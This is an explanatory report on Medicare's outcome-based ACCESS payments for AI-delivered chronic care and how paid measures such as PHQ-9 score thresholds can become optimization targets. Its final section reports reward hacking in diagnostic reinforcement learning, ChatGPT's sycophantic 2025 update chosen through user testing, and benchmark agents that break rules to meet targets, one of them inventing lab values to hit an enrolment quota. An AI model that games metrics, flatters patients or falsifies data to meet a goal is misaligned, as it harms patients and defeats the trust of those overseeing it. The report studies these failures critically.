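# Outcome-based payment for AI health care: how paid measures become what the software optimizes

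## Background: paying for AI care by its results

Under outcome-based payment, whoever pays for health care ties some or all of the money to a measured result, such as lower blood pressure or a better score on a depression questionnaire, instead of to the number of visits and procedures. Insurers and governments have tried versions of it with doctors and hospitals for decades, and in the United States it now extends to software. In July 2026, Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, began ACCESS, a ten-year test of outcome-based payment for companies that use technology to treat chronic illness. In November 2026, Medicare's parent agency issued a roadmap that proposes the same principle for AI used in chronic disease management, prevention, screening and lifestyle coaching (Bettelheim, 2026, *Trump's roadmap to paying for medical AI*).

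This report covers care-delivering AI, which is software that itself carries out part of a patient's treatment. It might hold therapy conversations, coach a patient on diet or adjust a medication, with or without a clinician approving each step. The vendor is the company that supplies the software. The payer may be an insurer, an employer or a public programme such as Medicare. A paid measure is any number that the vendor's payment depends on.

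### Degrees of autonomy

High blood pressure, or hypertension, is a convenient example because treating it consists largely of reading a number and changing a dose. *Payment for Clinical AI* (2026), a report from the Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), describes the same patient under three arrangements. Without AI, the patient records their blood pressure at home and brings the readings to an appointment, where a clinician decides whether to change the medication. With assistive AI, software monitors the readings between appointments and drafts dose changes, which a clinician must approve before they take effect. With autonomous AI, the software analyses the readings and sends the new dose to the patient without a clinician approving each decision, though clinicians may still supervise the system as a whole.

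Assistive AI can work only as fast as clinicians can check its drafts. One clinician told PHTI that it "just ends up dropping more work on clinicians", who could otherwise spend the time on billable visits. Autonomous AI removes that limit, which is why it attracts so much interest in a country where fewer than one in four adults with hypertension have their blood pressure under control.

The evidence is weaker for autonomous tools than for assistive ones. PHTI cites randomized trials in which assistive tools helped doctors follow treatment guidelines and helped lower blood pressure. For autonomous coaching, it cites a 24-week pilot in which blood pressure fell, but the pilot had no comparison group.

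The other standard example is the mental health chatbot, which PHTI's *Clinical AI Evidence and Policy Requirements for Scaling Adoption* (2026) pairs with autonomous prescribing for hypertension. Landi's *At CTA event, federal health officials outline AI ambitions* (2026) reports that Utah is already testing AI that refills prescriptions, and that clinicians disagree about whether such systems should ever act without a clinician involved.

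### Three ways to pay

Most American health care runs on fee-for-service: the payer pays for each visit, procedure or other billable service, so a provider earns more by doing more. Under pay-for-performance, payment rises or falls with measured quality, results or spending. Capitation is a fixed sum per patient per period, whatever care the patient uses, which gives the provider a reason to keep people well and to avoid unnecessary services. (It also gives the provider a reason to avoid necessary ones.)

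Fee-for-service prices are based on the assumption that more care takes more of somebody's time. A doctor can see only so many patients in a day, which limits the bill even when the incentive is to do more. Software has no such limit. Once a vendor has built a system that reviews blood pressure readings, each extra review costs little more than the computing power it uses. If a payer offered $10 per automated review, a vendor would collect $120 a year for each patient it reviewed monthly. Reviewing daily would bring in $3,650 at almost no extra cost, whether or not the extra reviews ever changed a dose. These figures are invented, but PHTI worries that new billing codes for autonomous AI would probably amplify the existing incentive towards volume. PHTI says elsewhere that AI that makes providers more efficient could make expensive care more profitable instead of more affordable.

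Prescription drugs, like AI products, are expensive to develop and cheap to reproduce. Amol Navathe, a former vice chair of the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, draws this comparison in Penn LDI's *How AI's Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety*. Payers limit drug use partly by making patients pay part of the price. But an AI product, unlike an approved drug, can change from month to month, so a fixed price soon stops matching its value.

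Early signs suggest that payers' fears have some basis. The consultancy PwC questioned actuaries at 27 US health plans in spring 2026, and 70% of the plans ranked providers' AI tools among their top three cost drivers, according to Word & Brown's *Healthcare Costs Poised To Jump 9% In 2027* (2026). These tools help providers document and code their work, which raises the amount paid per claim without a matching increase in care. They do not deliver care themselves, and health plans have their own reasons to blame providers for rising premiums. Still, higher spending is what one would expect from adding cheap software to a system that pays by the item.

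Pay-for-performance and capitation fit the technology better, but PHTI doubts that existing versions will lead to much adoption. A health system has to buy the software, retrain staff and redesign its work before it sees any return, and it usually has contracts with several payers, only some of which reward the result. When a patient receives many interventions over a year, it is also hard to tell which tool produced the result. One survey asked 276 organisations with contracts that reward them for holding down total spending about their use of digital technology for opioid addiction. Only a third had adopted any, and they used it alongside traditional care without replacing any of that care. Mass General Brigham, a large health system in Massachusetts, built a remote hypertension programme around home readings and treatment algorithms, but struggled to expand it, partly because no payment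 model would sustain it.

PHTI therefore argues for new models that pay for results and whose prices fall over time. Its account comes from a workshop that included technology developers and investors, who stand to gain if payers create a new payment channel, and it rests more on economic reasoning than on spending data. The reasoning about fee-for-service is hard to fault, but the case for paying by outcome is weaker. It requires an outcome that someone can measure, that reflects health and that the vendor's product caused, and PHTI itself concedes that much of primary care does not meet those conditions.

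### What payers can count

Contracts for software-delivered care mainly use three kinds of measure. The first is symptom scores, which come from questionnaires that patients fill in about how they have felt. In physical illness, readings such as blood pressure serve the same purpose. The second is engagement, or use of the product, measured by sessions completed, messages sent and days the patient opened the app. Engagement doesn't measure health directly, but a patient who never opens a therapy app cannot benefit from it, and the vendor's servers record use automatically. The third is savings on other care, which come from hospital stays, emergency visits and prescriptions that the patient would otherwise have needed. Nobody can observe this avoided care, so the payer has to estimate what spending would have been without the product and subtract what it actually was.

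Symptom scores look like the most direct of these, and two questionnaires dominate in mental health.

The PHQ-9 is a depression questionnaire on which patients rate how often, over the last two weeks, they have been bothered by each of nine problems: loss of interest, low mood, poor or excessive sleep, tiredness, changes in appetite, feeling like a failure, trouble concentrating, slowed or restless movement, and thoughts of death or self-harm. Each answer scores from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"), and the nine scores are added together. A further question, about how difficult these problems make work, home life and getting along with people, is not scored. The GAD-7 measures anxiety in the same way, with seven questions about nervousness, uncontrollable worry, restlessness, irritability and fear.

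| | PHQ-9 | GAD-7 |
|---|---|---|
| Score range | 0–27 | 0–21 |
| Usual cut-offs | 5 mild, 10 moderate, 15 moderately severe, 20 severe | 5 mild, 10 moderate, 15 severe |
| People with the disorder who score 10 or more | 88% | 89% |
| People without it who score below 10 | 88% | 82% |
| Correlation between two scorings of the same people | 0.84 (within 48 hours) | 0.83 (within a week) |

The figures for depression come from Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams (2001), in *The PHQ-9*. They gave the questionnaire to 6,000 patients in ordinary clinics. Mental health professionals who did not know the scores interviewed 580 of these patients by telephone. The cut-offs are multiples of five partly because clinicians find those easy to remember. Spitzer, Kroenke and colleagues (2006), in *A Brief Measure for Assessing Generalized Anxiety Disorder*, tested the GAD-7 in much the same way, with 965 interviews.

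Both teams wanted a quick way to find probable cases and grade their severity. They did not intend a high score to confirm a diagnosis. Of the 103 interviewed patients who scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9, 36 had major depression, 34 had a milder depressive disorder and 33 had no depressive disorder.

Neither study followed patients through treatment to see whether the score changed when they got better; both papers left that for later trials. In a follow-up article also called *The PHQ-9*, Kroenke and Spitzer (2002) reported preliminary data from about 100 older adults in a depression programme, whose scores fell by an average of 6.9 points in three months. They noted that the nurses treating these patients had also administered the questionnaire, which could have biased the results towards improvement. They also proposed the thresholds that clinicians still use: a fall of at least 5 points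 counts as a clinically significant response, a score below 10 as a partial response and a score below 5 as remission. Kroenke and Spitzer called these "simple rules of thumb" that require a clinician to evaluate the individual patient. Payment contracts that adopt the thresholds usually leave out that evaluation.

### When a measure becomes a target

An optimization target is a quantity that a person or an automatic process works to raise or lower. A thermometer on the wall measures a room's temperature. If it also controls the heating, its reading becomes a target, and holding a match under it will shut off the heat while the room is still cold. In AI health care, the adjustments might come from a manager reading a monthly dashboard, an experiment comparing two versions of a chatbot, or a training process that alters the model itself. Without anyone intending to deceive, each of these keeps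 whatever changes move the number in the desired direction.

Economists call the general problem Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. In the 1970s, central banks found statistical relationships involving the money supply and began to guide policy with them. The relationships then broke down, especially for the quantities the banks had chosen as targets. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart remarked that any pattern found in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He recalled in an account reposted as *goodharts law* (2018) that it was a humorous throwaway line. The popular version is that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target.

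Steele (1999), in *What Is Goodhart's Law?*, stresses that the original relationship may be genuine but depend on the institutions in place when the data were collected. Kroenke and colleagues found that higher PHQ-9 scores went with worse functioning and more days lost to illness, but this was in a research study, where no clinic earned more when a score went down. Their validation therefore cannot show whether the relationship survives a contract that pays for low scores.

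Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how governments evaluate social programmes, arrived at a similar principle in the mid-1970s. Campbell's law holds that the more people use a quantitative indicator to make social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it was supposed to monitor. It goes beyond Goodhart's law by including damage to the activity as well as to the indicator. In one of Campbell's examples, which resembles outcome-based payment, private contractors in Texarkana taught disadvantaged children and earned fees based on each pupil's gain on a test. The contractors turned out to be teaching the answers to specific questions on the final test. Campbell thought achievement tests might well be good indicators under normal teaching, but stopped being so when the score became the goal.

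Campbell also mentioned rumours of a subtler trick in such programmes, teaching only the children with the lowest initial scores. That produces apparent gains even if the teaching does nothing.

### Regression to the mean

The trick works because people chosen for an extreme reading tend to have a less extreme one later, even without treatment. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. A depression score reflects a patient's lasting condition plus temporary variation in how they felt that fortnight and how they answered that day. A group selected for high scores therefore includes a disproportionate number of people who were having an unusually bad time, and most of them will no longer be having one when they are next measured.

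The PHQ-9 figures allow a rough calculation. If scores are about equally spread out on both occasions, then:

expected later score = average + correlation × (initial score − average)

The interviewed patients scored about 5 on average, and the correlation between the two scorings was 0.84. For patients who start at 15, the expected later score is 5 + 0.84 × 10 = 13.4, an average "improvement" of 1.6 points in two days without treatment.

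Moods change more over three months than over two days, so the correlation over the longer gap should be lower. If it were 0.5, to use an illustrative figure, patients who start at 15 would have an expected score of 5 + 0.5 × 10 = 10. That is a fall of 5 points, the size that Kroenke and Spitzer would count as a significant response. The effect is smaller if the patients come from a more depressed group. If the group's average were 12 instead of 5, patients who start at 15 would fall only to 13.5.

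Payers can separate this drift from real improvement by following similar patients who start with equally high scores and do not get the product. Without such a group, they can't tell whether the software helped, because a vendor that enrolls people at their worst will see scores fall anyway. The same doubt applies to the 24-week blood pressure pilot. Regression happens without anyone trying to lower scores, but payment gives the company a reason to try, and its software can test thousands of small variations and keep the ones that bring in more money.

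## Medicare's payment formula for technology-enabled care

ACCESS is a good example of such an incentive because its rules and prices are public. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, designed it as a voluntary national experiment lasting from 5 July 2026 to 30 June 2036. Most of the rules appear in CMS's *Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions (ACCESS) Model Request for Applications*. CMS's *Model Payment Amounts and Performance Targets* gives the prices and targets that apply until the end of 2027. When CMS set these, it also revised some of the original terms, and a few of those revisions are important.

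According to CMS's *ACCESS Technical Frequently Asked Questions*, the experiment could become permanent only if evidence shows that it improves care without raising costs or cuts costs without harming care, and Medicare's actuaries certify that finding.

### Joining and enrolling

To join Medicare's ACCESS model, an app developer must enrol as a Medicare provider, appoint a physician as medical director, and comply with state licensing rules and the requirements of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical software. Every bill must name a Medicare-enrolled practitioner who delivered or supervised the care, but CMS's *ACCESS Model Outcome-Aligned Payment (OAP) Billing Guidelines* do not specify the type of practitioner.

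Within those limits, software can deliver much of the care. CMS includes "technology-led, clinician-supervised approaches", in which an application delivers the treatment and a clinician oversees it. Under a pilot called TEMPO, the FDA may let manufacturers supply certain devices to ACCESS patients before the agency has authorized the devices. In return, the manufacturers collect data on how they perform. Patients must give specific consent.

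Patients can join if they have Original Medicare, which the government runs itself, and a condition covered by one of four tracks. (People in Medicare Advantage, the privately run alternative, cannot.) The behavioural health track covers depression and anxiety, but excludes people with suicidal thoughts, psychosis, bipolar I disorder or moderate to severe dementia. A patient's year then runs as follows:

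1. The company explains the experiment and checks the patient's coverage with CMS. In the first year, CMS assigns one applicant in ten at random to a control group. These people keep their usual Medicare benefits but cannot join that track for 12 months.
2. The company confirms the diagnosis and obtains consent. After 90 days the patient may leave or switch to another company. The company may drop the patient only for limited reasons, such as a move out of its area or a loss of contact.
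3. Within 60 days of enrolment, the company submits baseline readings. If it misses the deadline, CMS removes the patient and the company has to enrol them again.
4. The company provides care for 12 months and submits new readings about once a quarter. CMS does not base payment on these interim values, but the company must send them on time.
5. The company submits final readings, and CMS calculates what it has earned.

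### Prices and the withheld half

CMS pays a flat annual amount for each patient, with a lower rate once the company has already treated that patient for a year.

| Track | Qualifying conditions | First year | Later years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early cardio-kidney-metabolic | High blood pressure, or two of: abnormal cholesterol, obesity or overweight with a large waist, prediabetes | $360 | $180 |
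| Cardio-kidney-metabolic | Diabetes, moderate kidney disease or artery disease | $420 | $210 |
| Musculoskeletal | Chronic pain | $180 | None |
| Behavioural health | Depression or anxiety | $180 | $90 |

These are maximum amounts. Medicare pays 80% and the patient owes the other 20%, which the company may waive if it does so for everyone in the track. For a first-year behavioural health patient, Medicare's share is therefore $144 and the patient's is $36. (An automatic federal budget cut takes another 2% off Medicare's payments, which would reduce $144 to about $141. The calculations below ignore it.)

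The company bills monthly. Medicare pays one-twelfth of its annual share each time, or $12 in behavioural health, until it has paid half of that share, normally after six months. CMS withholds the other half until it knows the results. In a reconciliation twice a year, CMS calculates how much of the full amount the company has earned for all the patients whose 12 months ended in the previous half-year.

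The flat price covers everything the company does for the condition. The company can't bill Medicare separately for the same patients, and drugs and laboratory tests have to come from businesses with no financial tie to the company. It therefore earns nothing extra for running more automated reviews.

### The targets

A patient meets the blood pressure target by finishing with a systolic pressure (the higher of the two numbers) either below 130 or at least 15 points lower than where they started. In examples from CMS's *Financial Structure and Clinical Performance Webinar* (2026), someone who starts at 152 needs to reach 137, someone who starts at 140 needs to get below 130, and someone who starts at 126 only needs to stay below 130.

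In CMS's table, the depression and anxiety targets depend on the patient's starting score. Patients who start below 10 on the PHQ-9 or GAD-7 meet the target if they finish below 10. Those who start at 10 or more must improve by at least 5 points on the PHQ-9 or 4 points on the GAD-7, even if their final score is below 10. A patient who goes from 12 to 9 on the PHQ-9 therefore counts as a failure, despite dropping below the usual cut-off for probable depression. Going from 24 to 19 counts as a success, though 19 is only one point below the severe range.

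The 5-point fall required for payment is Kroenke and Spitzer's rule of thumb. Patients normally need a score of at least 10 on one of the questionnaires to enter at the $180 rate, so many scores will fall through regression to the mean, whatever the company does.

Patients have to meet every target that applies to them. Everyone in the behavioural health track fills in both the PHQ-9 and GAD-7 questionnaires, whichever condition they have. Someone who starts at 16 on the PHQ-9 and 13 on the GAD-7 must finish at 11 or less on the first and 9 or less on the second. If either final score is too high, or the company fails to submit a final questionnaire on time, the patient counts as a failure.

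The company must also ask each patient one question about how much they have changed since treatment began, with answers from "very much improved" to "very much worse". For now, any answer satisfies the requirement, so a patient could answer "very much worse" and still count as a success. CMS wants the answers so that it can check whether its point targets match changes that patients notice. CMS also originally required a questionnaire about daily functioning, but later made it optional until at least the end of 2027.

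Other tracks can involve more hurdles. A patient in the early cardio-kidney-metabolic track may have separate targets for blood pressure, weight, cholesterol and blood sugar. If the patient had an 80% chance of meeting each one, and the four were independent, the chance of meeting all of them would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. (In practice some of these targets are easy. A patient who isn't obese meets the weight target by staying that way and not gaining more than 5%.)

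### The two adjustments

CMS does not pay patient by patient. It calculates one success rate for all of a company's patients in a track, which it calls the outcome attainment rate:

outcome attainment rate = patients who met all their targets ÷ all patients counted

People who quit or lose touch with the company stay in the count as failures. People who move out of the company's area or become ineligible drop out of it altogether. CMS then compares the rate with a threshold of 50%:

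share of payment earned = outcome attainment rate ÷ 50%

A company with an attainment rate of 50% or above earns the full payment. A company at 40% earns 40 ÷ 50, or 80%, of the full payment, which is a 20% reduction. CMS caps the reduction at 50%, which a company reaches when its attainment rate falls to 25%.

The other adjustment concerns duplicate care. CMS lists services that it regards as substitutes for what the company should be providing, and calculates the percentage of patients who did *not* receive any of them from someone else for the same condition. The threshold is 90%:

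share of payment earned = patients without substitute services (%) ÷ 90%

If 80% of patients had no substitute services, the company would earn 80 ÷ 90, or 89%, of its full payment. This cut cannot exceed 25%. In behavioural health, the list of substitute services includes a psychiatric diagnostic evaluation, the start of a collaborative care programme, and a rival digital treatment. CMS first proposed including individual psychotherapy but left it out of the revised list. Patients can still see anyone they like, and Medicare pays the other provider as usual. Only the ACCESS company loses money, which gives it a reason to discourage outside care.

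CMS applies only the larger of the two cuts, to avoid compounding the penalties. As a result, if a company with 40% attainment is already taking a 20% cut, the share of its patients without substitute services can fall from 90% to 72% before its payment drops further. Once attainment is below 37.5%, the outcome cut exceeds 25% and substitute services cannot affect payment.

### An example with 1,000 patients

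Suppose a company treats 1,000 first-year behavioural health patients for a full year. Medicare counts all their results in the same reconciliation, and fewer than 100 of them receive substitute services. Medicare's maximum payment is 1,000 × $144, or $144,000. The company receives $72,000 of this during the first six months, and the rest depends on how many patients succeed.

| Patients who meet all targets | Share earned | Total payment | Released at reconciliation |
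|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | $72,000 | $0 |
| 250 | 50% | $72,000 | $0 |
| 300 | 60% | $86,400 | $14,400 |
| 400 | 80% | $115,200 | $43,200 |
| 500 | 100% | $144,000 | $72,000 |
| 700 | 100% | $144,000 | $72,000 |

A company earns the withheld $72,000 as its successes rise from 250 to 500, so each additional success in that range is worth $288 ($72,000 ÷ 250), twice Medicare's share for a year of care. Additional successes outside that range earn nothing. A company with 100 successes could double that number without earning more, and a company with 500 gets no extra payment for helping the other half of its patients.

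Payment also jumps when a patient's score crosses a threshold. Suppose a company is on course for 450 successes, and one of its patients has met the anxiety target and lowered their PHQ-9 score from 15 to 11. A further one-point drop would earn the company $288. Once the score reaches 10, further improvement earns nothing more, even though a fall to 3 would mean something close to full recovery. The company also has less financial reason to focus on a patient whose score has barely moved, because the same effort would probably earn more with someone near the threshold.

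Companies have other reasons to care about these patients. CMS can expel companies with poor results, and it plans to publish each company's outcomes. Companies also can't know their final attainment rate in advance, so a cautious one will aim somewhat above 50%. CMS says the threshold will rise with each year of participation. If it rose to 60%, for example, additional successes would earn money between 30% and 60% attainment, and the value of each would fall to $240.

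Medicare also cuts the company's payment if too many of its patients receive substitute services. If the company meets the outcome threshold, up to 100 patients can receive a substitute service without a cut. Each additional patient who does reduces the payment by $160, until the cut reaches 25% at 325 patients.

### Filing a success early

CMS originally required companies to submit final results near the end of the 12-month period, even if a patient had reached the targets sooner. It said this was to make sure that improvements lasted. The revised rules allow what CMS calls early success reporting. Companies may submit final readings up to 180 days before the period ends in behavioural health and musculoskeletal care, and up to 90 days before in the two cardio-kidney-metabolic tracks.

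The latest filing date is 60 days after the end of the year. A company treating depression can therefore file anywhere from about day 185 to day 425, a window of eight months. The PHQ-9 covers only the previous two weeks, so the company can wait until the patient has had a good two weeks.

If a patient gets worse after the company has reported a success, the success still counts. CMS keeps collecting scores, but only for monitoring, auditing and evaluation. The company can also bill for the remaining months as long as it provides what CMS calls active care. This care may consist of periodic check-ins, with no minimum intensity beyond what is clinically appropriate.

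This is defensible because people who recover from depression in five months may stop opening the app, and it would be harsh to count them as failures for not filling in a form in month twelve. But it also means Medicare may pay in full for an improvement that lasted a few weeks.

This can get worse in the second year. The company needs a new baseline, because CMS does not accept questionnaire scores more than 15 days old. If the patient is still well, their score must stay below 10. If the patient has relapsed to 15, the score must come back down to 10, and the company can be paid twice for the same improvement, though at $90 the second time.

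### Safeguards

CMS anticipated several ways of manipulating the results and wrote rules against them:

- **Questionnaires.** Companies can't change the wording, answer options, order or layout. The form must not have a preselected answer, and patients must be able to go back to earlier questions. CMS will ask for screenshots of the version that patients see.
- **Blood pressure.** Readings must come from a validated upper-arm cuff that transmits them with a timestamp and a verifiable source. Nobody may type them in by hand, and each submission has to average at least three readings. Weight is looser, since patients may report it from a home scale.
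- **Doubtful diagnoses.** Some people have high blood pressure only when a clinician measures it. A company may start treating someone who reports a diagnosis of hypertension, but if home readings show that it was mistaken, it must tell CMS. It can then keep up to two months of payments. If it conceals the readings, CMS takes back everything.
- **Audits.** CMS may audit companies at random or because their data look unusual. It can demand device logs and recover payments for readings that a company cannot substantiate. It also watches for signs of overtreatment.
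- **Public results.** A public directory will show each company's outcomes, with risk adjustment to account for how sick its patients were at the start.
- **A control group.** The random assignment of one applicant in ten lets evaluators compare similar people with and without ACCESS care. CMS may change the ratio or end the randomization in later years.

Blood pressure readings are much better protected from manipulation than mood scores. A cuff sends its reading without the company's involvement, whereas the PHQ-9 rules cover the questionnaire but don't limit what a chatbot may say to patients in the days before they fill it in.

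The evaluation uses the control group to account for regression to the mean, but the payment formula does not. If 35% of patients would meet their targets without treatment, a company whose care had no effect would also reach 35% and earn 70% of the full amount. CMS would owe that money even if the evaluation showed that the care was ineffective.

### The case for ACCESS and the dispute over rates

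CMS's case begins with the weakness of fee-for-service, which Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, described at a launch event in September: "When we pay for activity instead of outcomes, we get more activity." *New Medicare ACCESS model aims to reward results, not volume* (Payerchin, 2026) also reports a story that Abe Sutton, the director of CMS's Innovation Center, told there. A woman in her seventies mentioned during a routine technology-enabled wellness check that she hadn't yet taken her blood pressure. She took it during the call, and the reading alerted her nursing team, which restarted her medication. A system of billable visits is poorly suited to this kind of contact between appointments.

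CMS also argues that existing alternatives shut out smaller companies. A large health plan or group of doctors tends to choose one digital vendor for each condition, and it has trouble telling which vendor produced which savings. ACCESS offers every qualified company the same price and lets patients choose. CMS reasons that a company can afford to let part of its income depend on results because each extra software interaction costs so little.

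CMS cites an analysis in which people with major depression had average medical costs of $8,814 a year, compared with $6,072 for people without it. A programme costing $180 would cover its price if it saved about 7% of that $2,742 difference. But the comparison doesn't show how much treatment would save, because people with depression often have other illnesses that would still cost money to treat if their mood improved.

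The main objection to the prices is that they are too low to pay for adequate care. A company receives at most $15 a month per patient for behavioural health. At an illustrative $100 an hour for a clinician's time, that buys nine minutes a month, or less than two hours a year. Conventional weekly therapy would use up the year's budget in two sessions, leaving nothing for software, finding patients or reporting data.

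Under ACCESS, a patient's regular doctor can bill Medicare about $30 for reviewing a company's updates and noting any action, up to three times a year, plus about $10 for helping the patient get started. For a patient with depression, the doctor can earn more than half as much as the company earns for treating the depression in the first year, and just as much in later years. *CMS is spreading the word on ACCESS* (2026), from NCPA, the association of independent pharmacists, advertises a similar opportunity to the association's members, with $100 per patient for three "engagements" a year.

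A critic quoted in ICD10monitor's *More Details on CMS ACCESS Model Emerge as Implementation Looms* warns that without money to cover the early phase, only the largest organizations may be able to take part, because tools, integration and data reporting are expensive.

CMS responds that it set the prices low on purpose. Sutton described them, in Payerchin's paraphrase, as rates "that require efficient use of technology". That seems a fair description, because at $15 a month software has to handle nearly all the contact with patients, and clinicians can step in only in exceptional cases. This could work well if the software is good at treating people and at recognizing when it can't. CMS does require companies to refer patients whose needs exceed what they can provide. Still, the wellness check depended on a nursing team that was available to respond.

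Low prices also make the success rate matter more to the business. Suppose the company with 1,000 patients spends $120,000 a year on its programme. With 400 successes, it receives $115,200 and loses $4,800. If it gets another 100 patients past the questionnaire threshold that counts as success, it receives $144,000 and makes a profit of $24,000.

A company could instead spend almost nothing. If its software costs $20 per patient per year to run, it can collect the guaranteed $72 and make a profit even if no patient improves. The deterrent is the threat of expulsion for falling below a minimum level of performance, but CMS has not given a number for that minimum in its published request for applications.

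### Enrolment, new conditions and the 2026 roadmap

By April 2026, CMS had accepted more than 150 organizations into ACCESS, most of which had not treated Medicare patients before, according to the medical association PALTmed (2026). By September it had accepted 160. Private insurers and other health plans covering 165 million people have pledged to adopt similar payment methods, so the formula may influence far more care than Medicare covers. In November, CMS was mailing letters about ACCESS to people with Medicare.

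The figures that officials gave in September are for organizations, not patients. It is too early for payment results because the first patients could not have enrolled before 5 July 2026. Companies treating depression can therefore file their first early successes in January 2027, and the first full years of care end in July 2027.

CMS is expanding the programme without waiting for them. In spring 2027 it will add tracks for heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a lung disease), substance use disorders and tobacco cessation (Vaidya, 2026, *CMS to add more chronic conditions to ACCESS model in 2027*). It will also lengthen the payment period for musculoskeletal conditions.

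In the clinical AI roadmap that CMS issued in November 2026, the administration wants to extend ACCESS to primary care and work with states on new ways to pay for AI in Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes. Bettelheim reports that CMS would begin with lower-risk uses and give AI more autonomy as evidence accumulates. CMS acknowledges the risks of fabricated answers and biased algorithms, but argues that regulators should weigh these against the delays and errors of existing care.

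The roadmap's proposed standard for safety and effectiveness is "better than today". This is sensible because human care is often poor or unavailable, but it requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. A 50% attainment rate does not provide that comparison, but the ACCESS control group could if CMS keeps it running long enough and waits for its results before giving the software more freedom.

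## How a payment rule reaches an AI system's behaviour

CMS pays the company, and the company decides what to do with its software. A target such as the 5-point fall in PHQ-9 scores can therefore affect patients in several ways. The company might train its model on the score, test different versions of the product and keep whichever scores best, or write the target into the software's instructions. Its managers might also plan features and staffing around the target. All of these except training can work without changing the underlying model and without anyone intending to produce a misleading score.

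### Training on the score

Developers train chatbots partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to the same message, a program gives each one a score called a reward, and training then makes high-scoring responses more likely. Reward hacking means scoring well in ways the designers did not want.

The obvious reward for a depression chatbot is the patient's final PHQ-9 score, but that score arrives months after most of the conversations and gives little indication of which of several hundred messages helped. It is more practical to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the final score from a conversation. The chatbot then learns to hold whatever conversations lead the reward model to predict low scores. Engagement is simpler to reward because it can be measured immediately.

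Researchers have built systems of both kinds. *TherapyGym* (2026) describes a therapy chatbot that practises on simulated patients while an AI judge scores its safety and its skill, using a rating scale for therapists. *Causal Reinforcement Learning based Agent-Patient Interaction with Clinical Domain Knowledge* (2025) describes a robot that encourages people with dementia to talk about their memories. Its reward depends on how much they respond and on their emotional state. A session that ends early costs the robot 200 points, while completing all the memory prompts or reaching the 50-round limit earns it 15. Talking may well be good for these patients, but a penalty that size leaves little room for someone who is tired and wants to stop. (Companion apps that discourage users from leaving raise the same worry in a commercial product.)

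Training on a medical reward has already produced reward hacking. *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models rewarded for naming the right disease began adding rare diseases to every case, because this sometimes earned points. They also gave vague diagnoses that the checking program accepted as matches for many diseases. The researchers then penalized both tricks, which they could do because each case came with a correct diagnosis to check against, unlike a PHQ-9 score.

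None of these projects involved a vendor training on a measure in its own contract. The prediction that vendors will do so is an inference from the incentive and from how easily the method transfers.

### Keeping the version that scores better

Software companies routinely run A/B tests, in which they give two versions of a product to different groups of users and keep the one with better metrics. The versions may use different models, or the same model with different instructions.

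Suppose an ACCESS company tests two messages inviting patients to fill in their final questionnaire. One just asks them to complete it, while the other first congratulates them on their progress and reminds them of good things they mentioned that month. If 42% of patients meet their targets with the plain message and 45% with the encouraging one, a company with 1,000 patients will earn an extra $8,640 (30 × $288) by switching to the second. The people running the test may believe that encouragement helps depressed patients, and perhaps it does. But a better mood and a more favourable answer produce the same score, so the test cannot show which of them the message caused.

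Something similar happened to ChatGPT in spring 2025, with user approval in place of a symptom score. OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and ChatGPT became more sycophantic (excessively flattering and agreeable). OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check (*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025).

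*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes how OpenAI chose a new version of ChatGPT, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. OpenAI made many candidate versions and tested the best few on users. One version, called HH internally, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back the next day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt wrong because it was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate whatever the user said. OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy, so the company weighed a few people's impressions against HH's good results with users, and chose HH.

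OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later, after users complained. The company said the model had been validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging them to act impulsively. Training contributed to the problem, but the A/B test would have favoured a flattering version whatever had caused the flattery.

### Putting the target in the instructions

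An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as databases and email. A company can give an agent a goal without training it, by writing the goal into its instructions. For example, the company might tell a care coordination agent that half its patients need to be at target by June.

In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) tested how agents respond to this kind of pressure. They wrote 40 scenarios, 19 of them in health care, drug development and clinical trials. In each, the agent had a task, rules to follow, and a performance indicator that was hard or impossible to meet honestly. The instructions came in two versions, one that demanded the result and one that only mentioned that it mattered.

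In one scenario, the agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients a day to join a clinical trial. The database held 55 patients, but only 30 qualified. The other 25 had a laboratory result of 10.5, above the limit of 10. An agent running on the model MiniMax-M2.7 treated these results as probable data entry errors, without evidence, and replaced all 25 with invented values between 5.1 and 7.5.

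A 2026 revision of the benchmark tests 12 models and uses a panel of AI judges to decide which violations were intentional. Claude Opus 4.7 committed none, GPT-5.5 broke the rules in 21.2% of runs and Grok 4.20 in 62.8%. Most models broke them in at least a quarter of runs. Across 473 pairs of runs, the models broke the rules 159 times when the instructions demanded the result and 139 times when they only mentioned that it mattered, a surprisingly small difference. When asked afterwards to judge their own runs, most models rated most of their violations as unethical.

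These percentages do not estimate how often agents misbehave at work, because the researchers deliberately built loopholes into some scenarios and no human checked the AI judges' verdicts. But the benchmark shows that an ordinary performance goal can be enough to make a capable model falsify medical data. Claude Opus 4.7's rate of zero suggests that developers can prevent this, at least in tests like these. Newer models will not necessarily do better. When Li and colleagues compared nine models with their predecessors, five had lower violation rates and four had higher rates.

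### Planning features and staff around it

A company can also change what surrounds its AI without changing the AI itself. For example, if a vendor's dashboard ranks patients by how likely a call is to change their result, its nurses will mostly phone people just short of a threshold. Every call may be good care, but the paid measure still determines who receives it.

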